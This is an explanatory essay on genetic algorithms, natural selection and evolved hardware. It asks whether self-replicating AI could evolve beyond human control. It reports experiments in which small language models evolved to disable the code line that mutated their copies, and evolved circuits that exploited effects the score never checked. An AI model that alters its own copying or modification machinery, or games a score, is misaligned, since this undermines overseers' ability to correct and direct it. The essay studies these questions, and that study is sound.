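# Genetic algorithms, Darwinian selection and the prospect of AI systems that evolve beyond human control

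## How natural selection and genetic algorithms work

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that improves solutions by imitating natural selection. A computer holds a population of candidate solutions, scores each of them, copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats the cycle for many generations. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) lists many applications of the method, including circuit layout, factory scheduling, weather prediction and writing computer programs. Whoever sets up the search has to supply a way of telling good solutions from bad ones, but does not have to know how to build a good one and may not know why the winning solution works.

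Some people conclude from this that machines improved by selection might become better than their designers can explain, and might displace humans if they came to reproduce. The novelist Samuel Butler explored the idea in a newspaper letter in 1863, and it now has serious defenders. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current work on AI agents and robots. Müller, an evolutionary biologist, warned in an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that such systems will be "particularly hard to control". Others think the inference is much too hasty. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that selection by itself does not make anything selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

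### Three conditions for natural selection

Darwin wrote about organisms struggling to exist in a finite and risky world. The geneticist Richard Lewontin wanted the logic of the argument without the scenery. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions:

1. The individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour.
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
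3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

A population will evolve as long as these conditions hold. They are stated in biological terms but do not require living matter. Lewontin held that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would do as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, natural selection is already occurring because that strain becomes more common.

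His most telling example comes from experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, the molecule that carries the genes of many viruses. They put RNA in a tube with a copying enzyme and chemical building blocks. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, which produced variants, and under the right conditions the faster-copying variants took over. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, a single variant molecule would leave about a thousand copies in twenty minutes, and a single original about thirty. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage. The RNA molecules meet all three conditions even though, by most accounts, they are not alive.

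Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the third condition in the 1970 wording, that fitness must be heritable, is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on reproduction from then on. The trait therefore has to be heritable, but fitness itself does not. Parents and offspring also need only be more alike than individuals drawn at random from different generations.

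Godfrey-Smith also does not require that variation be random, or that nature rather than a breeder do the selecting. On his account, AI development can therefore be evolution even when engineers change their systems on purpose. He concedes that selection may explain less in such cases, which seems right, because an engineer who knows which change will help and makes it deserves most of the credit for the improvement.

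Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them is perhaps not alarming in itself. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to languages, legal systems and car designs as well as to AI agents. Car designs evolve because cars differ from one another, manufacturers work from earlier blueprints, and reliable or economical designs sell more. But manufacturers, rather than the cars themselves, do the copying, and they can drop a model whenever they like. The conditions imply that a population will change, but they don't determine what it will change into, or who or what does the copying.

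### From biology to computing

Computer scientists used the idea before Lewontin stated it in this form, and Alan Turing compared training a machine with evolution in 1950. According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996), several researchers then independently thought of using evolution as an engineering tool. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg used "evolution strategies" to tune the measurements of devices such as airfoils. His first "population" had two members, a parent and one mutated offspring. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh (1966) evolved finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed set of states according to a diagram, by altering the diagrams at random and keeping the fittest.

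John Holland, at the University of Michigan, had the more general aim of studying how living things adapt and bringing the same mechanisms into computers. In *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975), he described the genetic algorithm as an abstraction of biological evolution. His version used a whole population and crossover, which mixes material from two parents. John Koza later applied the same scheme to computer programs and described it at length in *Genetic Programming* (1992). The boundaries between these schools have since blurred. Mitchell writes that no rigorous definition of "genetic algorithm" is generally accepted, and that people often use the term for methods far from Holland's original.

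### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The designer of a genetic algorithm first decides how to encode a candidate solution as a string of symbols. Mitchell gives the example of a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit. Two bits stand for each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits describes a route of 100 moves. The string is the genotype, the inherited description. The robot's path is the phenotype, the behaviour that the description produces. Mutation and crossover alter the string, and the algorithm then scores the path that the new string produces.

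To score a route, the program runs the moves and measures how far from the exit the robot ends up. A smaller problem is easier to follow by hand. Let each candidate be a string of eight bits, and let its fitness be the number of ones in it. Four random strings might look like this:

| String | Fitness | Chance of selection on each draw |
|---|---|---|
| 11010010 | 4 | 29% |
| 00111011 | 5 | 36% |
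| 10000100 | 2 | 14% |
| 01100001 | 3 | 21% |

The last column follows a common rule for choosing parents, in which each string's chance is proportional to its fitness. The four scores add up to 14, so the second string has 5 chances in 14. The rule works like a roulette wheel with slices in proportion to the scores. The program spins the wheel four times to pick four parents, and it can pick the same string more than once. On average, the best string fills 1.43 of the four places and the worst fills 0.57.

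The worst string, 10000100, is worth giving a chance of selection because it is the only one of the four with a one in the sixth position. If it drops out, no recombination of the other three can produce eight ones. The chance that all four spins miss it is (12/14)⁴, or about 54 per cent.

Suppose the wheel picks the first two strings as a pair. Crossover cuts both after the fourth bit and swaps the tails, which gives 11011011, with a score of 6, and 00110010, with a score of 3. One child scores higher than both parents and the other scores lower. Crossover doesn't change the total number of ones in this problem, so the children have nine between them, as their parents did. But it distributes them unevenly, which lets the next round of selection favor the child with more.

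Mutation then flips bits at random. If it flips the third bit of 11011011, the result is 11111011, which scores 7. That flip is lucky, because six of the eight possible flips would have turned a one into a zero and lowered the score. Mutation is also rare. At one flip per thousand bits, a rate that Mitchell calls fairly typical, more than 99 in 100 eight-bit strings come through unchanged. The remaining zero in 11111011 is in the sixth position, so the string's descendants will reach a perfect score only by inheriting a one there from the weakest string's line or through another lucky mutation.

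The offspring replace the old population and the cycle repeats. It stops when a candidate reaches the target score or the allotted generations run out, usually after 50 to 500 or more. Progress can be uneven. In Mitchell's eight-bit demonstration, the best string, with six ones, disappeared in the first generation, although the average score rose from 3 to 3.5. Many programs therefore carry the best candidate over unchanged, a practice called elitism.

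There are only 256 possible eight-bit strings, so a computer could check them all. The robot's 200 bits allow about 10⁶⁰ routes, far more than any computer could try.

### Other ways of improving a machine

Developers train most current AI systems with gradient descent and reinforcement learning rather than genetic algorithms. Popular accounts often confuse these methods with evolution. The methods differ in what varies, what the program copies, and whether it finds the direction of improvement by trial or computes it.

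| Method | What varies | What the program copies | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Strings that encode solutions | The better strings, with crossover and mutation | Found by trial |
| Genetic programming | Whole programs | The better programs, with parts exchanged | Found by trial |
| Evolution strategies, as applied to language models | A model's internal numbers | The current model, many times, with noise added | Estimated from trials |
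| Gradient descent | The internal numbers of one model | Nothing | Computed |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's actions or answers | Usually nothing | Computed, from the results of trials |

Genetic programming is the method most closely related to genetic algorithms. Each candidate is a program or formula stored as a branching tree, and crossover swaps branches between two parents. For example, swapping the bracketed parts of (x + 2) × y and x − (y × y) gives (y × y) × y and x − (x + 2). Because branches can be any size, offspring may be longer or shorter than their parents, and a solution's structure can evolve along with its details.

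Gradient descent works differently. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights; a large language model has billions. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight at once, then moves all the weights a small step downhill. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the rule as s → s − η∇L, where s stands for the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the step size. With a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the loss at w = 1 is 4 and the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Mutation changes w without using the slope. From w = 1, selection would discard a mutation to 0.8, where the loss is 4.84, but keep one to 1.3, where the loss is 2.89.

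Genetic algorithms and gradient descent are more closely related than they look. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that mutating a network's weights and keeping the improvements amounts to gradient descent with random noise when the mutations are very small. In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) found that a simple genetic algorithm with elitism also follows the gradient on average.

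With larger mutations, selection and gradient descent can give different results. Suppose the loss is (1 − ab)² and both a and b are zero. Changing either one alone leaves the loss at 1, so the slope is zero and gradient descent never moves. A mutation that raises both to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.56, and selection keeps it. A genetic algorithm also works where there is no slope to compute, as when the score is the number of ones in a string, because it uses only the score itself.

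Reinforcement learning combines trial with calculation. In the form that developers use on language models, the model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards them, and the training program computes a change to the weights that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trials take place among answers. In evolution strategies they take place among models, a difference that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, describe as exploring the space of parameters rather than the space of actions. They tested as few as 30 versions of a language model per round, each with a little random noise added to all its weights, and scored the answers. The update was

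θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Rₙεₙ

where θ is the current set of weights, N the number of versions, εₙ the noise in version n, Rₙ that version's score relative to the average, and α the size of the step. Noise that came with a good score pulls the weights towards itself, and noise that came with a bad score pushes them away. The program then discards all 30 versions. No winner survives as it would in a genetic algorithm; the trials serve to approximate a gradient, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains.

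Because the method needs only scores, it can work toward goals that backpropagation, the standard technique for computing gradients in a network, cannot handle. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used a goal that concerned the relation between a model's answer to a question and its answer to a separate question about its own knowledge. The model processes the two questions independently, so standard backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across them.

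The results so far are good but narrow. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Qiu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights from 31 to 67 per cent. Their best reinforcement-learning run on the same model reached 55 per cent. This result covers one kind of puzzle and a model that is small by current standards. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, needs large populations, and describes backpropagation as the typical method for training language models.

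Gradient descent is not Darwinian selection by Lewontin's conditions, because it involves one network, with no population and no offspring. Arthur places it in a wider category, cumulative selection, which requires only that a system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the one before in how long it lasts. He admits that the variation in gradient descent is not purely random. His category is a reasonable way to classify processes of improvement, but it does not require reproduction, which is what the fear of displacement is about. A network does not leave descendants by getting better at its task in training. Selection in Lewontin's sense begins once there are many models and some leave more copies than others, whether because people choose them or for some other reason.

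## How selection corrects errors and accumulates improvement

People sometimes describe evolution as a process that corrects its own errors, which can mean two different things. Selection corrects errors after they happen, because variants that do worse leave fewer copies, while accurate copying prevents errors from arising.

Suppose copying turns a working gene into a faulty one at a rate μ per generation, and carriers of the fault leave a fraction s fewer offspring. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, derives the share of the population that carries the fault once selection and copying errors balance as q = μ/s. With one error per thousand copies and a 10 per cent disadvantage, about 1 per cent of the population carries the fault at any time. Selection never eliminates the fault, because copying keeps producing new errors,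 but more accurate copying or stronger selection lowers the share.

Evolution would stop if copying were perfect, because selection has no effect on a population of identical individuals. Errors have to be rare enough for selection to remove the harmful ones and common enough for a beneficial one to appear occasionally.

### Cumulative selection

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of selection with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each of which can be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings. A computer generating ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have produced fewer than 10²⁵.

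Dawkins's program started from a random string, copied it repeatedly with occasional random errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target line, and began again from that copy. In the run he printed, it reached the target in 43 generations. It was much faster than guessing whole lines at random because it kept partial successes. Guessing one character at a time, and keeping each correct one, would take an average of 27 guesses per character, or 28 × 27 = 756 for the whole line. Guessing the whole line at once would take an average of 27^28 guesses, or about 10^40, because the 27s are multiplied rather than added.

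The method still depends on fairly accurate copying. Suppose the program makes 100 copies of the finished line, and each character has a 5 per cent chance of changing. About 24 copies are intact, and selection can keep one of them. If the chance is 20 per cent, only about one copy in 500 is intact, so most generations contain none and the program loses letters it had already found.

Dawkins acknowledged that the example is misleading in one important way, because evolution in nature has no distant target. He fixed the target in advance, and the program scored each copy by comparing it with that target, so it could not find anything he didn't already know.

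*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hintze chose the task but the program contained no stored solution. A simulated agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It was controlled by a table of 64 letters, with 12 possible letters in each place, which allows about 10⁶⁹ tables. The score was the share of 80 trials that the agent handled correctly. The agent's sensors had a blind spot, so it could not tell the blocks apart at a glance, and a table that did not use memory could score at most 0.775. The starting table scored 0.475. Each step produced 20 varied offspring and continued from a high-scoring one that could itself reproduce. After 107 steps, the table handled all 80 trials correctly.

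### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, an American working on evolutionary theory in London, found a way to separate what selection does from everything else that changes a population. In the form that Frank gives, his equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any measurable trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its copies. The bars mark averages over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The expectation, E(wΔz), measures change during copying, with each parent weighted by the number of copies it leaves. The sum of these two terms is the change in the average trait multiplied by average fitness.

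Suppose four programs solve 2, 4, 6 and 8 tasks, for an average of 5, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies. If the copies are exact, the next generation solves 4, 6, 8 and 8 tasks, for an average of 6.5. Average fitness is 1, so the covariance equals the gain of 1.5. If careless copying lowers each copy's score by half a task, the copying term is −0.5 and the new average is 6. If an engineer instead rewrites every copy to solve two more tasks, the copying term is +2 and the new average is 8.5.

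Deliberate redesign therefore belongs to the same term of the equation as random error. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) assigns every evolutionary force other than selection to this term. If each of the four programs had left one copy, the covariance would have been zero, and the engineer's rewriting would still have raised the average by two. So the rapid improvement of AI systems is not by itself evidence that Darwinian selection is acting on them.

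The division is less clear in practice, because engineers often write ten versions of a change and keep one. Choosing among the drafts is selection, but it appears as change during copying when one compares only the released programs. In Frank's treatment of biology, selection among the genes inside an individual likewise appears as biased transmission when one compares individuals. Whether AI development counts as selection or as redesign therefore depends partly on which copies one counts.

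The equation also does not predict how a population will evolve. It accounts exactly for one round of change, but *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) acknowledges that the equation, in its most abstract form, lacks the information needed to follow a population through many rounds.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error a sequence can survive. Take a sequence of L symbols, and let u be the chance of an error in each symbol when it is copied. The chance that a whole copy is free of errors is (1 − u)ᴸ. Suppose the best sequence makes σ copies for every copy that a rival makes. It keeps its place only if its exact copies alone outpace the rivals:

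σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

Taking logarithms gives L < ln σ / −ln(1 − u). When u is small, −ln(1 − u) is almost equal to u, so the limit is roughly

L < ln σ / u

With σ = 10 and u = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 symbols.

| Length of sequence | Copies without error | Exact copies for each copy a rival makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 2,300 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.07 |

At 5,000 symbols the best sequence still copies itself ten times as fast as the others, but almost all of its copies are defective and it disappears. Stronger selection helps little, so a long sequence can be preserved only if copying is already accurate. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to about 4,600, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it tenfold, to about 23,000.

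This creates a puzzle about the origin of life. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the length limit at roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols for molecules that copy themselves without proofreading. As Frank explains, a sequence that short could not hold the instructions for error-correcting enzymes, and it could not grow longer without those enzymes.

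The formula makes the strong assumption that one sequence is the best and all the others are equally inferior, and it ignores mutations that restore the best sequence. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns that the inverse relation between length and error rate does not hold in general, and *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes a case in which fitness declines gradually, with no threshold. The figure of 2,300 is therefore best taken as an illustration. The underlying problem extends beyond molecules, and *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies the same idea to evolving computer programs.

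### Exact copying in software

Computers copy far more accurately than cells do. A copying program can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, before and after the transfer. If the numbers differ, it copies the file again. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly corrupted file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing.

A language model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits. With σ = 10, the error threshold would require fewer than about one error in 50 billion bits. Copying with error checks meets this limit easily, and the limit is probably too strict, because a model can tolerate many small changes to its weights. Software doesn't face Eigen's puzzle, because engineers built the error correction before anything had to evolve.

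AI systems that copy themselves have too little variation for selection to act on. Hintze argues that a language model that reproduces by copying its own weight file does not evolve, because the copy is perfect. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) also says that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation. Even in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), where small programs copy themselves inside a simulation, the mutations come from a routine that overwrites random bytes.

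Accidental mutation is possible in software, but it is a very weak source of change. On a real computer, a checksum would catch most disturbances during copying. A fault that struck the stored file afterwards could still get through, and later copies would preserve it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that once an automaton can reproduce, random disturbances from outside are enough to start Darwinian evolution. That is right for an abstract automaton that copies its own description without checking it.

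Most accidents would also do harm. In one of Hintze's experiments, small language models reproduced by writing out a program that trained their offspring, and errors in the writing served as mutations. In three successive generations of 20 offspring, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and all the others failed to reproduce. One error changed a file name from "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", so the model was saved where it would not be found.

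Selection tends to make copying more accurate. Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator that copied itself exactly only 5.5 per cent of the time, and let a population of 100 compete for computing power. After 16 generations the figure was 92 per cent. In another experiment, models copied their own weights and changed a few at random. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as errors accumulated. In twelve other populations, mutated weights led the models to write "#0" in the line of code that introduced the changes. The computer then ignored the rest of the line, so every copy was exact. These models took over because none of their offspring carried a fatal error, and evolution stopped.

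Selection can still act when copying is exact, but no new variants arise. If a thousand different models already exist and some spread faster than others, perfect copying will preserve their differences, and the faster-spreading models will make up a growing share of the total. Selection ends when one kind has displaced the rest.

To go further, a lineage needs another source of variation. Developers can retrain a model, merge the weights of two models, or rewrite the code around a model, which language models increasingly do themselves. Retraining from scratch is expensive and can lose many of the parent's abilities. Hintze trained a blank copy of a small existing model, with 600 million weights, on the original's output. After two billion tokens, or fragments of text, and about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the copy had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over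 guessing on a set of benchmarks. Copying the weights and then training the copy a little further would be much cheaper and would keep most of the parent's abilities. Hintze suggests this but did not test it.

One reassuring interpretation is that AI evolution cannot start by accident. A stolen weight file copied from server to server will not mutate into a new strain as a virus does, because a person or program has to change it.

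The less reassuring reading is that evolution goes faster when the changes are directed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. The environment changes so that individuals should now choose a certain action 60 per cent of the time instead of 40, and one individual in 10,000 already does. Lo and Zhao ask how many generations the population takes to cut the growth it loses through wrong behaviour by 99 per cent.

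- With selection alone, it takes about 145 generations, because the rare individuals must first multiply.
- If the others also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned, it takes 22. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, which leaves 0.9²², or about 10 per cent, of the gap after 22 generations. The loss shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, to about 1 per cent.
- If they also try out a variant of themselves before learning, which closes a random share of the gap up to half, it takes 6.2.

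The ranking depends on Lo and Zhao's assumptions. They assume that learning and search move in the right direction and vary only in how far they go. They also leave out mutation, so selection alone would never produce a new behaviour that nobody had at the start. When they give the search a wrong target, it reaches that target faster too.

The two readings are compatible, since one is about how evolution starts and the other about how fast it runs. But the second weakens Hintze's suggestion that such evolution may limit itself. Selection favours exact copying because random changes mostly do harm. If a system could change its copies in ways that mostly helped, changed lineages would outgrow unchanged ones, and selection would favour change instead. Proposals to block mutation by design would have to deal with deliberate changes as well as accidental ones.

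### Local optima and open-ended improvement

Even fast evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Dawkins's phrase has no local optima, because each correct letter raises the score whatever the other letters are. But suppose an eight-bit string scores one point for each 1 it contains, except that 00000000 scores 9. Selection will lead to 11111111, which scores 8. Flipping any single bit lowers the score to 7, and reaching 00000000 requires flipping all eight at once. At one flip per thousand bits, that happens in one copy in 10²⁴.

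Larger mutations and more varied populations make it easier to escape a local optimum. Redesign also helps, because an engineer can make several changes together or temporarily accept a worse version to reach a better one. This is a further reason to expect directed change to produce improvements faster than random mutation.

A population can escape a local optimum and still fall far short of open-ended improvement, in which it keeps producing new abilities indefinitely. Dawkins's program cannot improve further once it has found the phrase, and the populations in Lo and Zhao's model settle on a single best behaviour. Improvement continues only if the problem keeps changing, for instance because competitors are improving too.

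Success at reproduction also doesn't have to make a system more capable. Hintze selected one lineage of small language models for copying themselves accurately and with little computation. The computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the models lost their attention layer, which lets a language model relate one part of a text to another but wasn't needed for copying. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its selection. After 300 steps, it could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about them.

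## Evolved designs that their makers cannot explain

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He proposed making a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped that the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

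Predicting a machine and explaining it are therefore different things. When people say that nobody can explain an evolved design, they may mean any of the following:

- Nobody designed it. No person chose the arrangement of its parts or had a reason for it.
- Nobody predicted it. The result surprised the people who set up the search.
- Nobody understands it after study. Competent people have examined it and still cannot say how it works.

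Nobody designs the products of a genetic algorithm in detail, and they often surprise researchers. Opacity, where a system works but nobody can say how, is much rarer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolving programs that surprised researchers. It defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so whether a result counts as surprising depends partly on the experimenter. The paper also points out that many ordinary programs produce output that nobody can predict without running them, and that many of the results it collects are easy to understand afterwards.

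### A chip that tells two tones apart

The best-known candidate for a design its maker cannot explain is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. He used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that specified what each cell did and which of its neighbours supplied its inputs.

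The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Many people thought the task impossible because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds and the waves last about 100,000 times as long.

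Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer configured the real chip with each string in turn, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, it distinguished the tones with only rare spikes in its output, and the spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

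To find which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that froze cells at constant values and kept each freeze that did no harm. Only 32 cells remained unfrozen. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. In one case the damage was severe, even though the cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

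Evolution could exploit effects like these because the score measured only the output. Engineers use the cells as logic gates, whose outputs are either high or low, but physically a cell is a group of transistors that can also produce voltages in between. The score did not penalize circuits for using those voltages.

The design depended heavily on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked over the temperature range of about ten degrees that the laboratory had gone through during the experiment, but began to make mistakes when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb near the chip or opened all the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

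Thompson and Paul Layzell later studied how the circuit works in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They found that it responds to the length of each pulse in the wave, which is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Soon after a pulse begins, the whole circuit settles into a state that, as far as they could measure, does not change until the pulse ends. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output is correct for the length of the pulse.

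Something must store that length while the circuit is inactive. Thompson and Layzell guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the chip, but they could not confirm it. Neither a simulation nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They did work out how the later stages turn a small difference at the end of the pulse into a steady output. They could also explain the unconnected cells, which lie along or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical. Interfering with the cells had much the same effect as changing the delays on those paths in a simulation.

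The two engineers left one physical effect unexplained but understood most of the rest of the chip, so the popular story that nobody has any idea how it works is wrong. Inman Harvey, whose theory had guided Thompson's choice of mutation rate, told Discover magazine that one can't analyse how evolved robots work, but that was too pessimistic for this circuit at least.

### Oscillators and an accidental radio

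*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which the researchers could explain only the most famous result. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors through programmable switches. He wanted a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times a second without a capacitor, the component that normally supplies the timing. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so he also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Without that credit, selection would have had no basis for favoring one early circuit over another.

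Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds that each measurement took. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance. In many of these circuits the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close, which confirmed the explanation.

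The ten real oscillators were harder to explain. Bird and Layzell ruled out one mechanism, in which two frequencies combine to give a third. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly played a part, but nobody could probe the circuitry inside them.

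Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The computer could restart them, whether the iron was on or off, but only by setting the switches again in the original order. Bird and Layzell supposed that the circuits depended on some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that only this order produced.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) concluded that engineers who use evolution have to trust the entire design process. But it also contains a good counterexample from Jason Lohn, who worked on evolved hardware at NASA. He noted that several algorithms had arrived at designs that other inventors had already patented, so someone already understood those designs even though nobody had designed the evolved versions.

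### Sorting networks and a spacecraft antenna

A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, such as "compare items 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". Designers try to sort a given number of items with as few comparisons as possible. For 16 items, the human record fell from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and later 60 in 1969.

In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) applied populations of 65,536 networks to the problem. He started them with 32 comparisons that most of the best networks shared. Selection then got stuck at 65 comparisons, partly because most of the random tests had become too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. Hillis added a second population, made up of test cases, which scored points when the networks failed them. The tests became harder as the networks improved,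 and the best network got down to 61 comparisons. That beat every human design except M. W. Green's record of 60.

Hillis later wrote, in *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), that he had examined his evolved sorting programs carefully and had no explanation of them simpler than the instructions themselves. But anyone can prove that a 16-item sorting network works by testing it on all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, sequences of zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these correctly will sort any other sequence of 16 items.

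NASA's evolved antenna was for Space Technology 5, a mission of three satellites weighing about 25 kilograms each. Linden, Hornby and colleagues encoded each antenna as a series of construction commands, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The program simulated each antenna and scored it on how well it radiated in the required directions and matched the transmitter and receiver. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team ran two algorithms that represented the antenna differently and built the best antenna from each.

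While those antennas were in flight tests, NASA changed the orbit, and the four-armed design no longer met the requirements. The team altered the scoring, restricted the search to a single unbranched wire, and had a new antenna within a month. It went into space on 22 March 2006. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a contractor's conventionally designed pair. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, and the conventional one about five.

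The evolved antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and Linden and colleagues thought an expert would be unlikely to produce such a shape. An engineer can use ordinary physics to compute from the shape how the antenna will radiate, as the program did to score it, but nobody can give a designer's reason for each bend.

Nobody designed any of these devices in detail, but they differ in how far they surprised people and how far anyone could explain them.

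| Device | Surprising? | Unexplained after study |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone circuit | Yes; many thought the task impossible | What stores the length of a pulse |
| The accidental radio | Yes; Layzell wanted an oscillator | Little of importance |
| Layzell's real oscillators | In their sensitivity, though not in their function | How they keep time |
| Hillis's sorting network | No; he was looking for short networks | Why this list works, though tests can prove that it does |
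| NASA's antenna | In its shape | No general reason for the bends, though physics predicts the performance |

### From opacity to loss of control

Thompson gave a good explanation of why evolved circuits are hard to follow. Human engineers cannot think about every interaction in a complicated device at once, so they divide it into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at several levels. These restrictions exist for the designer's benefit. A search that judges only the behaviour of the whole device does not need them, and may produce a device that does not divide into parts with separate jobs.

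The same reasoning applies to gradient descent. Nobody chooses the individual weights of a neural network, and ordinary training rewards good outputs whether or not people can follow how the network produces them. A developer who switched from evolutionary methods to gradient descent would not get a system that is easier to understand.

Evolution can also produce designs that people can read. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, writes code that engineers can inspect. How readable a design is depends largely on what the designer allows the search to build. Bird and Layzell note that constraining evolution makes circuits more transparent but loses any advantages an unconventional design might have had.

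Opacity doesn't by itself put a machine beyond control either. An oscillator that stops when somebody unplugs a soldering iron is no threat. Its makers could switch it off, erase it or decline to copy it without understanding how it worked.

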